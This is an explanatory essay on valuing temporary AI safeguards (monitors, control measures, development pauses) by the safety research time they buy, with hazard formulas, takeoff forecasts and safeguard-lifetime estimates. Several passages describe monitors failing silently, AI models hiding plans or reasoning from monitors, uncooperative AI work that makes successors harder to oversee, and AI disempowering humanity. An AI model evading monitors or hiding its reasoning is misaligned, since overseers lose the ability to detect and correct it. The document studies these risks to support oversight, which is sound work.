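# Valuing temporary AI safeguards by the research time they buy

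## What does it mean to value a safeguard by the research time it buys?

AI safeguards are the rules, tools and procedures that companies and governments use to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them will probably stop working eventually. A monitoring program that catches misbehavior in today's systems may miss it in a more capable one, and a legal limit on computing power becomes less effective as programmers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips. One way to value such a safeguard is by how much useful safety research people and AI systems can finish before it fails.

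The decline has already begun for monitoring. Developers now commonly use a second AI model to read an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block harmful actions before they happen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

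The case for having such a safeguard anyway is that it gives researchers time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the premise that safety progress takes time. He argues that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems they build won't destroy humanity, they will sooner or later build one that does. He thinks this holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because how much they get done still depends on how long they have. A safeguard that lasts two years is then a bit like a cofferdam, a temporary wall that only has to keep a river out until engineers finish building a bridge pier.

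### Windows, research time and delay

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An interim measure is a safeguard that people expect to stop working after some time or at some level of AI capability, and its window is the period during which it still works. Some windows last a fixed time, as with a law that expires after three years. Others end when AI systems reach a certain level of capability, so their length depends on how fast AI improves. A monitoring system's window could last three years if AI improves slowly, but only four months if it improves quickly.

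Length alone is a poor guide to value, since a year in which nobody does any safety research buys nothing. Useful research time corrects for this by weighting each part of the window by how much safety research people and AI systems do in it. Write r(t) for the rate of safety research at time t, with today's rate set to 1. A window of W months then contains

$$U = \int_0^W r(t)\,dt$$

months of useful research time. Twelve months at today's rate come to 12. If AI assistants triple the rate for the last six months, the same window holds 6 + 18 = 24. To credit the safeguard fairly, one also has to subtract the research that would have happened without it. And r(t) is not something anyone can read off an instrument. The values in circulation are mostly expert guesses.

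Net delay is a separate quantity that measures how much later a capability arrives with a measure than without it, after any catch-up. Suppose a company stops training new models for twelve months but keeps collecting chips and research ideas. When it resumes training, it moves faster than before and reaches the dangerous capability only seven months later than it would have without the pause, so the net delay is seven months. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040, a net delay of ten years. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

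Research time is a deliberately narrow measure of a safeguard's value, and it misses some good reasons to have one. Companies already use AI agents in financial services and critical infrastructure. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring in these settings can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. A monitor that stops an agent from wiping a hospital's records is valuable even if it gives alignment researchers no extra time. The measure also leaves out other uses of that time. Carlsmith mentions preparing society for advanced AI more generally, strengthening the agreements that hold AI development back, and working on enhancing human intelligence, which some advocates of a long pause prefer to alignment research at present levels of human ability.

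### Restraint and control

Interim measures buy time in two ways, and a simple model that Carlsmith published in March 2025 helps to distinguish them. In the model, an AI developer's capability frontier is the most powerful systems it has built so far, and its safety range is the most powerful systems it could build and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether this works. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and it widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or steer development when safety requires it.

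Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). They also need the discipline to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime (capability restraint). Restraint achieves little if nobody uses the time to make safety progress.

Restraint buys time by postponing dangerous capability. A company with a lead over its rivals can use some of that lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race, but the companies that stay in will go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. Governments can slow everyone at once. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways for the US to do this, including a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier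 models, rules on how companies divide their computing power, and a waiting period, with a best guess of nine months, between the end of a model's training and the company's use of it for AI research.

Control consists of measures that prevent serious harm even if the AI system is misaligned, such as monitoring, tight limits on what the system can access, and human sign-off on risky actions. These measures need not slow AI development, so their net delay can be zero. Instead, they raise the level of capability at which a possibly misaligned system becomes too dangerous to use. People can therefore keep using stronger systems for longer, including for safety research.

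The two fit together in what Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research and the other security factors, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures widen this zone, and restraint slows the passage through it.

A hypothetical example shows how control and restraint combine. Suppose AI capability rises by 2 points a month on an arbitrary scale, and AI systems become really useful for safety research at 60 points but, without control, too dangerous to use at 70. Researchers then have five months to use them. Control that raises the danger point to 80 gives them ten months. Restraint alone, if it halves the rate of progress, also gives them ten. Both together give them twenty, because control doubles the usable range and restraint doubles the time it takes to cross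 it. This assumes that control works all the way to 80, which is hard to know for real systems.

If a pause collapses, development resumes and people may have some warning before a dangerous system exists, whereas if control fails, the dangerous system is already running. Carlsmith argues that the sweet spot is a scarier place to spend time than any earlier stage, since the systems in it may be unable to take over only because the countermeasures are working. A month under control can produce far more useful research than a month of early pause, but it can also carry more risk.

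### Recursive self-improvement and the takeoff period

How long a window lasts depends on the speed of AI progress. That speed may change sharply through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Forecasters mark the stages of this process with milestones. The ones below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025).

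| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all of an AI project's coding work, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all of the AI research as well, making human researchers obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | In nearly every kind of cognitive work, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional |

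The takeoff period runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At its start, AI systems write all the code, so a company can set up experiments much faster, but the limited number of chips to run them on becomes the bottleneck. Progress then depends heavily on what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI system with the taste of the best human researcher gets more out of every experiment, and the project reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it has such a system.

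After that, new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the AI systems' taste keeps improving. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no additional chips. Otherwise, progress stalls until the developer gets more computing power. The project's simulations range from reaching superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher to stalling.

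Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. With Lifland's own settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures by judgment, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model also relies heavily on judgment, because data support only some of its settings and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that it now expected the Automated Coder sooner.

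For an interim measure, the spread in these forecasts matters more than any single figure. A control method that fails at the level of top-expert-dominating AI might work for years after the Automated Coder arrives, or for only a few months. Restraint during takeoff directly changes how long it works.

### From a 2022 argument to the 2026 open letter

People who worry about AI risk have long wanted more time. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez clearly set out the idea that people can work to produce time, and that this work can be compared with research. They had nearly always encouraged technically minded people to work on the core problems of alignment, but now argued that more alignment researchers should work on "buying time" instead, for example by building tests that reveal dangerous behaviour or by persuading AI companies to take the risks seriously.

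Their main reason was that a researcher who works on alignment for a year adds one year of work, while one who delays advanced AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year. In a field of 300 people, a one-month delay adds 25 person-years of research. They also thought the time just before advanced AI would be especially valuable, because the field would be larger, understand the problem better and have AI assistants. They found it plausible that a year of research with such assistants would be worth five to ten years of research at the time of writing. Their other two reasons were that many researchers would be better at buying time than at alignment research, where a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, and that efforts to buy time could also improve coordination between companies.

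They recommended that roughly 40–60% of alignment researchers focus on buying time, and believed that about 20% were doing so. These figures are the estimates of three people, who also assumed that alignment is hard and that advanced AI was 5 to 15 years away. Whether such a shift would be worthwhile is still disputed. They also noted that the main benefit of tests for dangerous behaviour might be that a company never deploys a catastrophic system, rather than the time gained.

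By 2026 the idea had reached the companies' own staff. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early count put the number of signatures at 1,171. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total within a day of publication, and by August it had passed 1,300. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has publicly supported managing the pace of AI development. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

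The signatories reasoned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Carlsmith had called this kind of preparation "building the brakes" a few months earlier.

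Pacing means deliberately slowing advances in AI capability without necessarily stopping them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August and called the term vague. By its reading, paced automated AI research could still bring much faster progress than today's. IFP found empirical support for rapid movement towards automated AI research, but judged that the case for serious danger, and for pacing as the remedy, rests more on qualitative argument. The signatories wanted time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but did not estimate how many months any of that would take.

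## How can a month of delay be given a value?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option of more time. A natural way to measure the value of a month's delay is by how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives a formula for this value from the danger that still lies ahead, the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and the danger people face while they wait.

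The model follows a single AI company through the takeoff period. It includes rivals only as a limit on how late the company can be. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can check the formulas with ordinary algebra. The numbers are much less reliable. They come from forecasters' judgments or illustrative choices, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates.

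### Hazard and how it adds up

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It is easier to work with than probability because hazards add up. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe during that year is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

or about 11%. The answer is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe that happened in March can't happen again in July. The gap widens as the danger grows. An H of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75%, and twice that H corresponds to 94%. A monthly hazard can even be larger than 1, which just means that catastrophe would probably come within the month.

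Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of operating a model for a month. The total grows with time because every day the model runs gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with the capability gained, however long that takes.

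A company that takes twice as long to get from one level of capability to the next therefore doubles the state hazard along the way and leaves the step hazard unchanged. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the company's existing model is still dangerous. So slowing down doesn't make anyone safer unless something else improves in the meantime. In the model, that something is safety knowledge, and the hazard at any moment is

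$$\lambda = [\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,]\;e^{-S}$$

Here F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The function h gives the state hazard at each level of capability, and k gives the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard from then on. The safety yield is the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard. In the scenario, it is 8.3% for a company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety.

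The scenario also needs an assumption about when the danger comes. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal throughout, and that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the upper half of the capability scale. Because AI systems speed up their own development, the company crosses that upper half in the last three months. Monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and reaches 1.20 by the end, a rate at which catastrophe has about a 70% chance of occurring within a month. Nobody has measured any of this, and the results that follow depend considerably on the low hazard at the start.

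### The formula

Suppose the company stops capability research for a short time, carries on with safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed, at the same pace. Call the hazard still ahead A. This is all the cumulative hazard between now and the end of the takeoff period if the company doesn't pause. Call the knowledge that a month of research adds m. A small addition to S lowers every later hazard by about the same small fraction, so a month of research saves mA. In exchange, the company spends an extra month operating the model it already has. Call the hazard of standing still w. It contains only state hazard, because capability isn't moving. The value of a month of delay is then

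$$v = mA - w$$

At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. The safety yield of 8.3% corresponds to an m of 0.0861. (The two differ slightly because knowledge accumulates continuously, like compound interest.) So

$$v = 0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235 \approx 0.117$$

In terms of probability, the first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Twelve months are worth less than twelve times as much, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. The hazard of waiting also shrinks as knowledge grows, and it shrinks at the same rate. That makes the correction simple: a pause of δ months counts as

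$$\frac{1 - e^{-m\delta}}{m}$$

effective months. For a 12-month pause this comes to 7.48, and 7.48 × 0.117 is 0.875. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. One can check this by following the two effects separately. A year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which turns 1.386 into 0.493, and the year of waiting adds 0.018. By the same formula, a second year would bring the probability down to about 18%.

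Gan obtained m by working backwards from the 40%. Both percentages come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. The calculation therefore illustrates the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that pauses work, let alone that a one-year pause nearly halves the risk.

Even as a translation of Lifland and colleagues' judgment, the fit rests on the questionable assumption that the whole fall from 75% to 40% comes from an extra year of research. They gave the 40% figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the company's computing power frozen. But Lifland and colleagues also expected the regime to push companies to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer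 but more expensive designs and spend more on monitoring. If part of the fall comes from these measures, m is too high.

### If research teaches less

If m is half its fitted value and the risk of catastrophe without a pause is still 75%, a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 57% instead of 40%. Keeping the risk without a pause at 75% is a modeling choice. If the models are as dangerous as before and research is half as productive, the company also learns less on the full-speed path, so the risk without a pause rises to 93.5% and the pause lowers it to about 81%.

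The sign of v depends much less on m than the size of v does. At the start of the takeoff period, mA is larger than w as long as m is above 0.0017, a fiftieth of the fitted value. A pause then would lower the risk even if safety research were nearly useless, because the Automated Coder is not very dangerous to operate in this scenario. But w rises steeply as models get stronger, so the same pause near the end of the period can raise the risk.

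If research yields no knowledge, m is zero and waiting only adds danger. A year's pause at the start then adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this point more generally. If hazard depends only on the level of technology, slower progress means more time at each risky level, so speeding up lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. If each new technology instead carries a fixed one-off risk, speed does not change the total.

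This is a good argument against delay for its own sake. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve with time, whatever the state of technology. In that example, speeding up technology can turn a future with some chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Safety research with a positive m improves safety in this way. The case for delay therefore depends mainly on whether safety improves as time passes or only as technology advances.

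The rule that useless research makes a pause harmful can fail if the company catches up afterwards, because the formula assumes that it resumes at its old pace. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so a company that pauses for a year at the start finishes the takeoff period only 5.2 months late. It also passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Even if the research were useless, the pause would add 0.028 of hazard during the wait and remove 0.201 afterwards, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result is fragile because it requires step hazard to rise only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up could add more hazard than it removes.

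### What a regulator can promise

A government that slows AI development might want to promise a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard in any month. It might also want to promise a deadline, which limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive, so that a rival can't overtake. Lifland and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month as an example, and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

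The scenario has a deadline of 12 months and a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. With no safety knowledge at all, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. The fastest way to learn is to put all of the company's computing power into safety research, which raises m from 0.0861 to 0.236. (That is 20 times the usual computing power for only 2.7 times the learning, because returns diminish.) The minimum learning time is then

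$$\frac{\ln(2.82/0.0492)}{0.236} = \frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

Every schedule must meet this minimum, because the knowledge has to exist by the time the final model does. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 more that the deadline allows. At the fitted productivity, it needs only 17.2 months. At half that productivity, it would need 34.4 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, which means that a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove at least 4.8% of all later hazard.

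Passing this threshold doesn't guarantee success, because a company that uses every chip for safety research for 30 months never builds the next model. So Gan also constructs a policy that succeeds, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company stays at the Automated Coder and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of its computing power a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research.

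This policy must halve the hazard one more time than the minimum, because the company is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the last milestone, and step hazard then doubles the total. It meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which means removing about 5.8% of later hazard a month. Between 0.57 and 0.69, some other policy might work, but nobody has found one or ruled it out.

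Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2% chance at the fitted productivity. Customers get no AI services from the company until month 30, so they lose all of the value they would have received over two years and 13% of the value over five. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning would keep both promises and reduce customers' five-year value by only 4.1%, with an 8% chance of catastrophe.

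A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep but increases the value customers lose. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43% of the five-year value under learn-then-replay.

The ceiling itself accounts for surprisingly little of the reduction in risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, so a company could stay within the ceiling every month and still be about as dangerous as one at full speed. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down only when it would otherwise break the ceiling uses the same 12 months of delay and ends with a 64.5% chance of catastrophe. If research is half as productive as hoped, that company falls 25 months behind and its risk rises to about 82%, against 75% at full speed, because it spends longer with dangerous models.

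These thresholds are fractions of a productivity value that came from a guess. If the true value is half the fitted one, it lies below both 0.57 and 0.69. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and concludes that such measurements would make the two promises practical. The model also omits whether companies would comply, how assessors would measure hazard, and how they would tell safety research from capability research. In the model, the regulator has to choose a rule before learning how productive research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is closer to how regulation might work in that respect, because society learns about a technology's dangers both by developing it and by waiting, and restraint now preserves the option of stopping later.

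### Lower starting risks

Many people would put the risk far below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, whose median answers were 5 to 10%. These estimates cover different periods and outcomes from the scenario, so they are only a rough guide. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries, Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

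The table below gives the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, for lower starting risks. It applies the formula with every hazard scaled down in proportion.

| Risk without a pause | Fitted productivity | Half the fitted productivity | Research teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 57% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
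| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The pause removes a larger share of the risk when the starting risk is low, but fewer percentage points. At the fitted productivity, it cuts a 75% risk by a little under half, or about 35 percentage points, and a 5% risk by more than 60%, or about 3 points. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds the same pattern for a policy that takes computing power from customers and delays no milestone. That policy lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%.

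The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when the starting risk falls because the ceiling falls too. Gan sets the ceiling so that a company that slows down to meet it uses exactly the available year. This puts the ceiling at 0.0102 a month for a starting risk of 25% and 0.0018 for 5%, and the final model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling in every case. If a government kept the ceiling at 0.0492 instead, a lower starting risk would make its task easier. With a starting risk of 25%, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling, the minimum learning time would fall to about 10.5 months, and the first threshold would fall to 0.35. With a starting risk of 5%, about three months of learning would be enough.

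When the danger is small, other drawbacks of waiting start to matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers one of them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of those who live to see it. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

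The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom finds that launching earlier is better when safety progress is fast, because a short wait is enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting improves safety little. The longest delays make sense when progress is between these extremes, though even these are mostly under ten years. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

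A remaining life expectancy of 40 years amounts to a risk of death of about 0.002 a month, close to Gan's w of 0.00235 at the start of the takeoff period. With a starting risk of 75%, adding this to w lowers the value of a month only from 0.117 to 0.115. With a starting risk of 5%, it removes about half of the value. At around 2.4% the value falls to zero, and delay stops being worthwhile for people alive today, even at the fitted productivity. This leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom sets aside for later work. Anyone who gives them much weight would accept longer delays, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a few years of waiting.

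### Does the knowledge last, and does the danger end?

In the formula, a month of research lowers all later hazard. That is right only if what researchers learn from today's models remains useful for much stronger ones. Some of it probably won't. For example, techniques for reading a model's written reasoning lose much of their value if later models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

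Gan tests this with a version in which half of the knowledge is lost between the start and the end of the takeoff period. In the test, the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability-research computing power into safety research. The pause lowers a 75% risk to 15% if all the knowledge lasts, but only to about 31% if half of it does. The loss affects learn-then-replay more, because it relies heavily on what the company learns at the beginning. Its threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.07, so it would exceed the ceiling even at the fitted productivity.

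There is little direct evidence on how much safety knowledge carries over to new models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares harmful responses across eight model releases from four families. Between generations, attempts to elicit harmful responses became more successful overall against GPT models (by 8%) and Claude models (by 10%), and less successful against Pixtral (by 7%) and Qwen (by 5%). This evidence is indirect, because a company may know how to make a model refuse harmful requests and still release one that refuses less often, for instance to make it more helpful. But the results do show that a new model isn't automatically as safe as the previous one.

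The other large assumption is that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Gan stops counting hazard at top-expert-dominating AI, reasoning that such a system, if people still control it, could help align its successors. At the end of the full-speed path, operating the final model carries a hazard of 0.60 a month. If this hazard continued and ordinary safety research reduced it by 8.3% a month, it would add 0.60 ÷ 0.0861, or about 7, to cumulative hazard, five times as much as the whole takeoff period adds. Catastrophe would then be practically certain at full speed and still about 95% likely after a year's pause.

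Yet the formula would value a month of delay about six times as highly in that world, because new knowledge would have much more future hazard to reduce. A high v therefore doesn't mean that a pause is enough. Gan's test of continuing danger doesn't show this, because it scales all hazards down to bring the total risk at full speed back to 75%. With this scaling, a year's pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by about 55 percentage points whether or not the danger continues.

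In both versions, safety research keeps reducing the hazard after the takeoff period for as long as any danger remains. If progress stopped while some danger remained, the cumulative hazard would grow without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that unless the hazard eventually falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain and a pause can only postpone it.

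## How can the lifetime of a safeguard be estimated?

Gan's formula puts a value on a month of safety research, but a safeguard supplies such months only while it works, and nobody knows in advance when it will stop. Engineers have the same problem with pumps and light bulbs. They estimate the chance that the device still works at each future date, and the same approach works here. Write q(t) for the chance that a safeguard still works t months from now and r(t), as before, for the rate of safety research. Over the next T months, the expected useful research time is

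$$U = \int_0^T q(t)\,r(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a monitoring system that still works has a 5% chance of failing in any given month, and research continues at today's rate. Then q(t) is about e^(−0.05t), and a 24-month period contains

$$\frac{1 - e^{-1.2}}{0.05} \approx 14$$

working months. The system has about a 30% chance of lasting the whole period.

Failure loses more research time if the most productive period comes late. If AI assistants triple the rate of research in the second year, 24 months without failure would provide 48 months of useful research time. The 5% failure rate cuts this to about 24, because the monitor has only a 55% chance of still working when the second year starts.

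AI safeguards face stronger models every few months, so the convenient assumption of a constant failure rate is probably wrong. If the monthly rate instead climbs steadily from zero to 10%, the chance of lasting 24 months is still 30%, but the yield rises to about 17 working months because most failures come later.

### Combining safeguards

Some safeguards only work together. For example, a monitor that flags suspicious actions is useless without people to review the flags. If each part has a 5% monthly failure rate and they fail independently, the pair has a monthly failure rate of about 10% and is expected to work for only about 9 of 24 months.

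In other cases either safeguard is enough, as when a company runs an AI agent on an isolated computer and also monitors what it does. The yield is then 14 + 14 − 9, or about 19 months. The second safeguard adds only five months because most of the time it duplicates the first.

Even those five months depend on the safeguards failing independently, but two monitors built on the same AI model will probably miss the same tricks. The table shows how the yield changes if part of each safeguard's failure rate comes from causes that disable both at once.

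| Working months out of 24 | No shared causes | Half of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards needed | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Either is enough | 18.9 | 16.8 | 14.0 |

Shared causes of failure make a pair of safeguards last longer when both are necessary, because the pair has fewer separate ways to fail, but they shorten its lifetime when one safeguard is a backup for the other. The backup case is more worrying for AI, because a more capable model tests every safeguard at once. Assuming that a safeguard and its backup fail independently is therefore optimistic unless they rely on very different things, such as a monitor's judgment and a physical limit on network access.

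### Failure that nobody notices

If a monitor crashes, the company finds out quickly. It can stop its AI agents and repair the monitor or switch to a backup, losing some research time. But a monitor can also fail because a new model misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't detect. There are then fewer alarms, which looks like good news, and researchers keep trusting the model's work.

With a 5% failure rate, the safeguard works for 14 of 24 months, whether or not anyone notices the failure. If nobody does, the other ten are months of false assurance. If each of those months does more harm than 1.4 working months do good, the company would have been better off not using the AI system at all. Testing every three months would cut the false assurance to about one month if the tests always caught a failure. Real tests miss some failures, so the true figure is probably between one and ten months.

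EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built a model of whether human oversight keeps up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides this work into cooperative work and uncooperative work, which tends to make later systems harder to oversee. In the simulations, observed misbehavior usually rises along with actual misbehavior, so warning signs are informative. Their absence is much less informative, because EleutherAI found that "every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same".

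One remedy is to keep old models and retest them with newer methods to see how much the original tests missed. EleutherAI predicted that a newer audit would reveal more misbehavior in the same model, and it found some support for this in documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. Retesting measures silent failure only in retrospect, but it could help planners estimate realistically how much today's tests miss.

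### From capability levels to months

If a safeguard will fail at a certain level of capability, turning its lifetime into months requires a forecast of how quickly AI gets there. Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario provides one, in which the AI systems themselves make research ten times as fast by the end. At full speed, the company reaches capability level F, on the scale from 0 to 1, after

$$t(F) \approx 17.3\,\ln\!\left[1 + 2.03\,(1 - 10^{-F})\right]$$

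months. The quarters of the scale take very different amounts of time.

| Part of the capability scale | Months at full speed | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 9% |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 16% |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 27% |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 48% |

A control method that works for the first half of the scale lasts 15.1 months. Extending it to three quarters could be a major technical achievement but would add only 1.9 months. If development slowed to a sixth of its earlier pace from the halfway point, perhaps because of a limit on computing power, the same extension would add about 11.5 months. The slowdown alone would not make the original method last longer, because that method fails at the halfway point regardless of the pace afterward. Slowing development therefore multiplies the time gained from better control and monitoring.

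The multiplier is smaller if the safeguard can also fail for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a leaked password or careless staff. With a 5% monthly failure rate from such causes, the extension yields 1.8 working months at full speed and 8.8 at a sixth of the pace, a little under five times as many.

Measuring control by research time also understates its value at high capability, because the third quarter of the capability scale takes less than two months at full speed but carries slightly more hazard than the previous 15 months combined.

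A naturally slower takeoff helps less than one might expect. In Gan's 36-month version, the first half of the scale takes about 32 months, but the third quarter still takes only 2.7 months because computing power has had longer to grow by then. No one knows which version is closer to the truth. Gan cites forecasts for the takeoff period with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so calculating U for several paths and weighting the results makes more sense than picking a single path.

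### Where the estimates come from

Estimating a safeguard's lifetime requires both the capability level at which it fails and the date when AI reaches that level. The most direct evidence about the level comes from testing the safeguard on each new model and seeing how quickly its performance drops. But the model has to exist first, so the warning may come late. The tests are also becoming harder to design. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

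Forecasters often estimate the date by extending a trend. METR's best-known trend is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. If a safeguard will fail when the horizon is eight times today's, three doublings from now, the update cuts its expected lifetime from 21 months to about 10.5.

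The growth rate of AI time horizons seems to be better known than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At 3.5 months per doubling, that error would move a safeguard's estimated failure date by about four months. The error matters less if researchers measure both today's models and the safeguard's limit on the same tasks.

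Different measures also give different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but found that progress on other metrics sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The relevant trend for a safeguard is that of the ability that defeats it, such as hiding a plan from a monitor, and for many safeguards nobody has a long record of that ability.

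Models of inputs such as computing power and research labor can include changes that no past trend shows, such as AI systems taking over AI research, but they need many more assumptions. In the median failing run of EleutherAI's model, the share of uncooperative work passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI systems contribute as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest runs, this takes five months. With the model's central settings, the uncooperative share settles at around 25%. Halving only the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems lowers it to just under 10%, the level EleutherAI treats as high risk.

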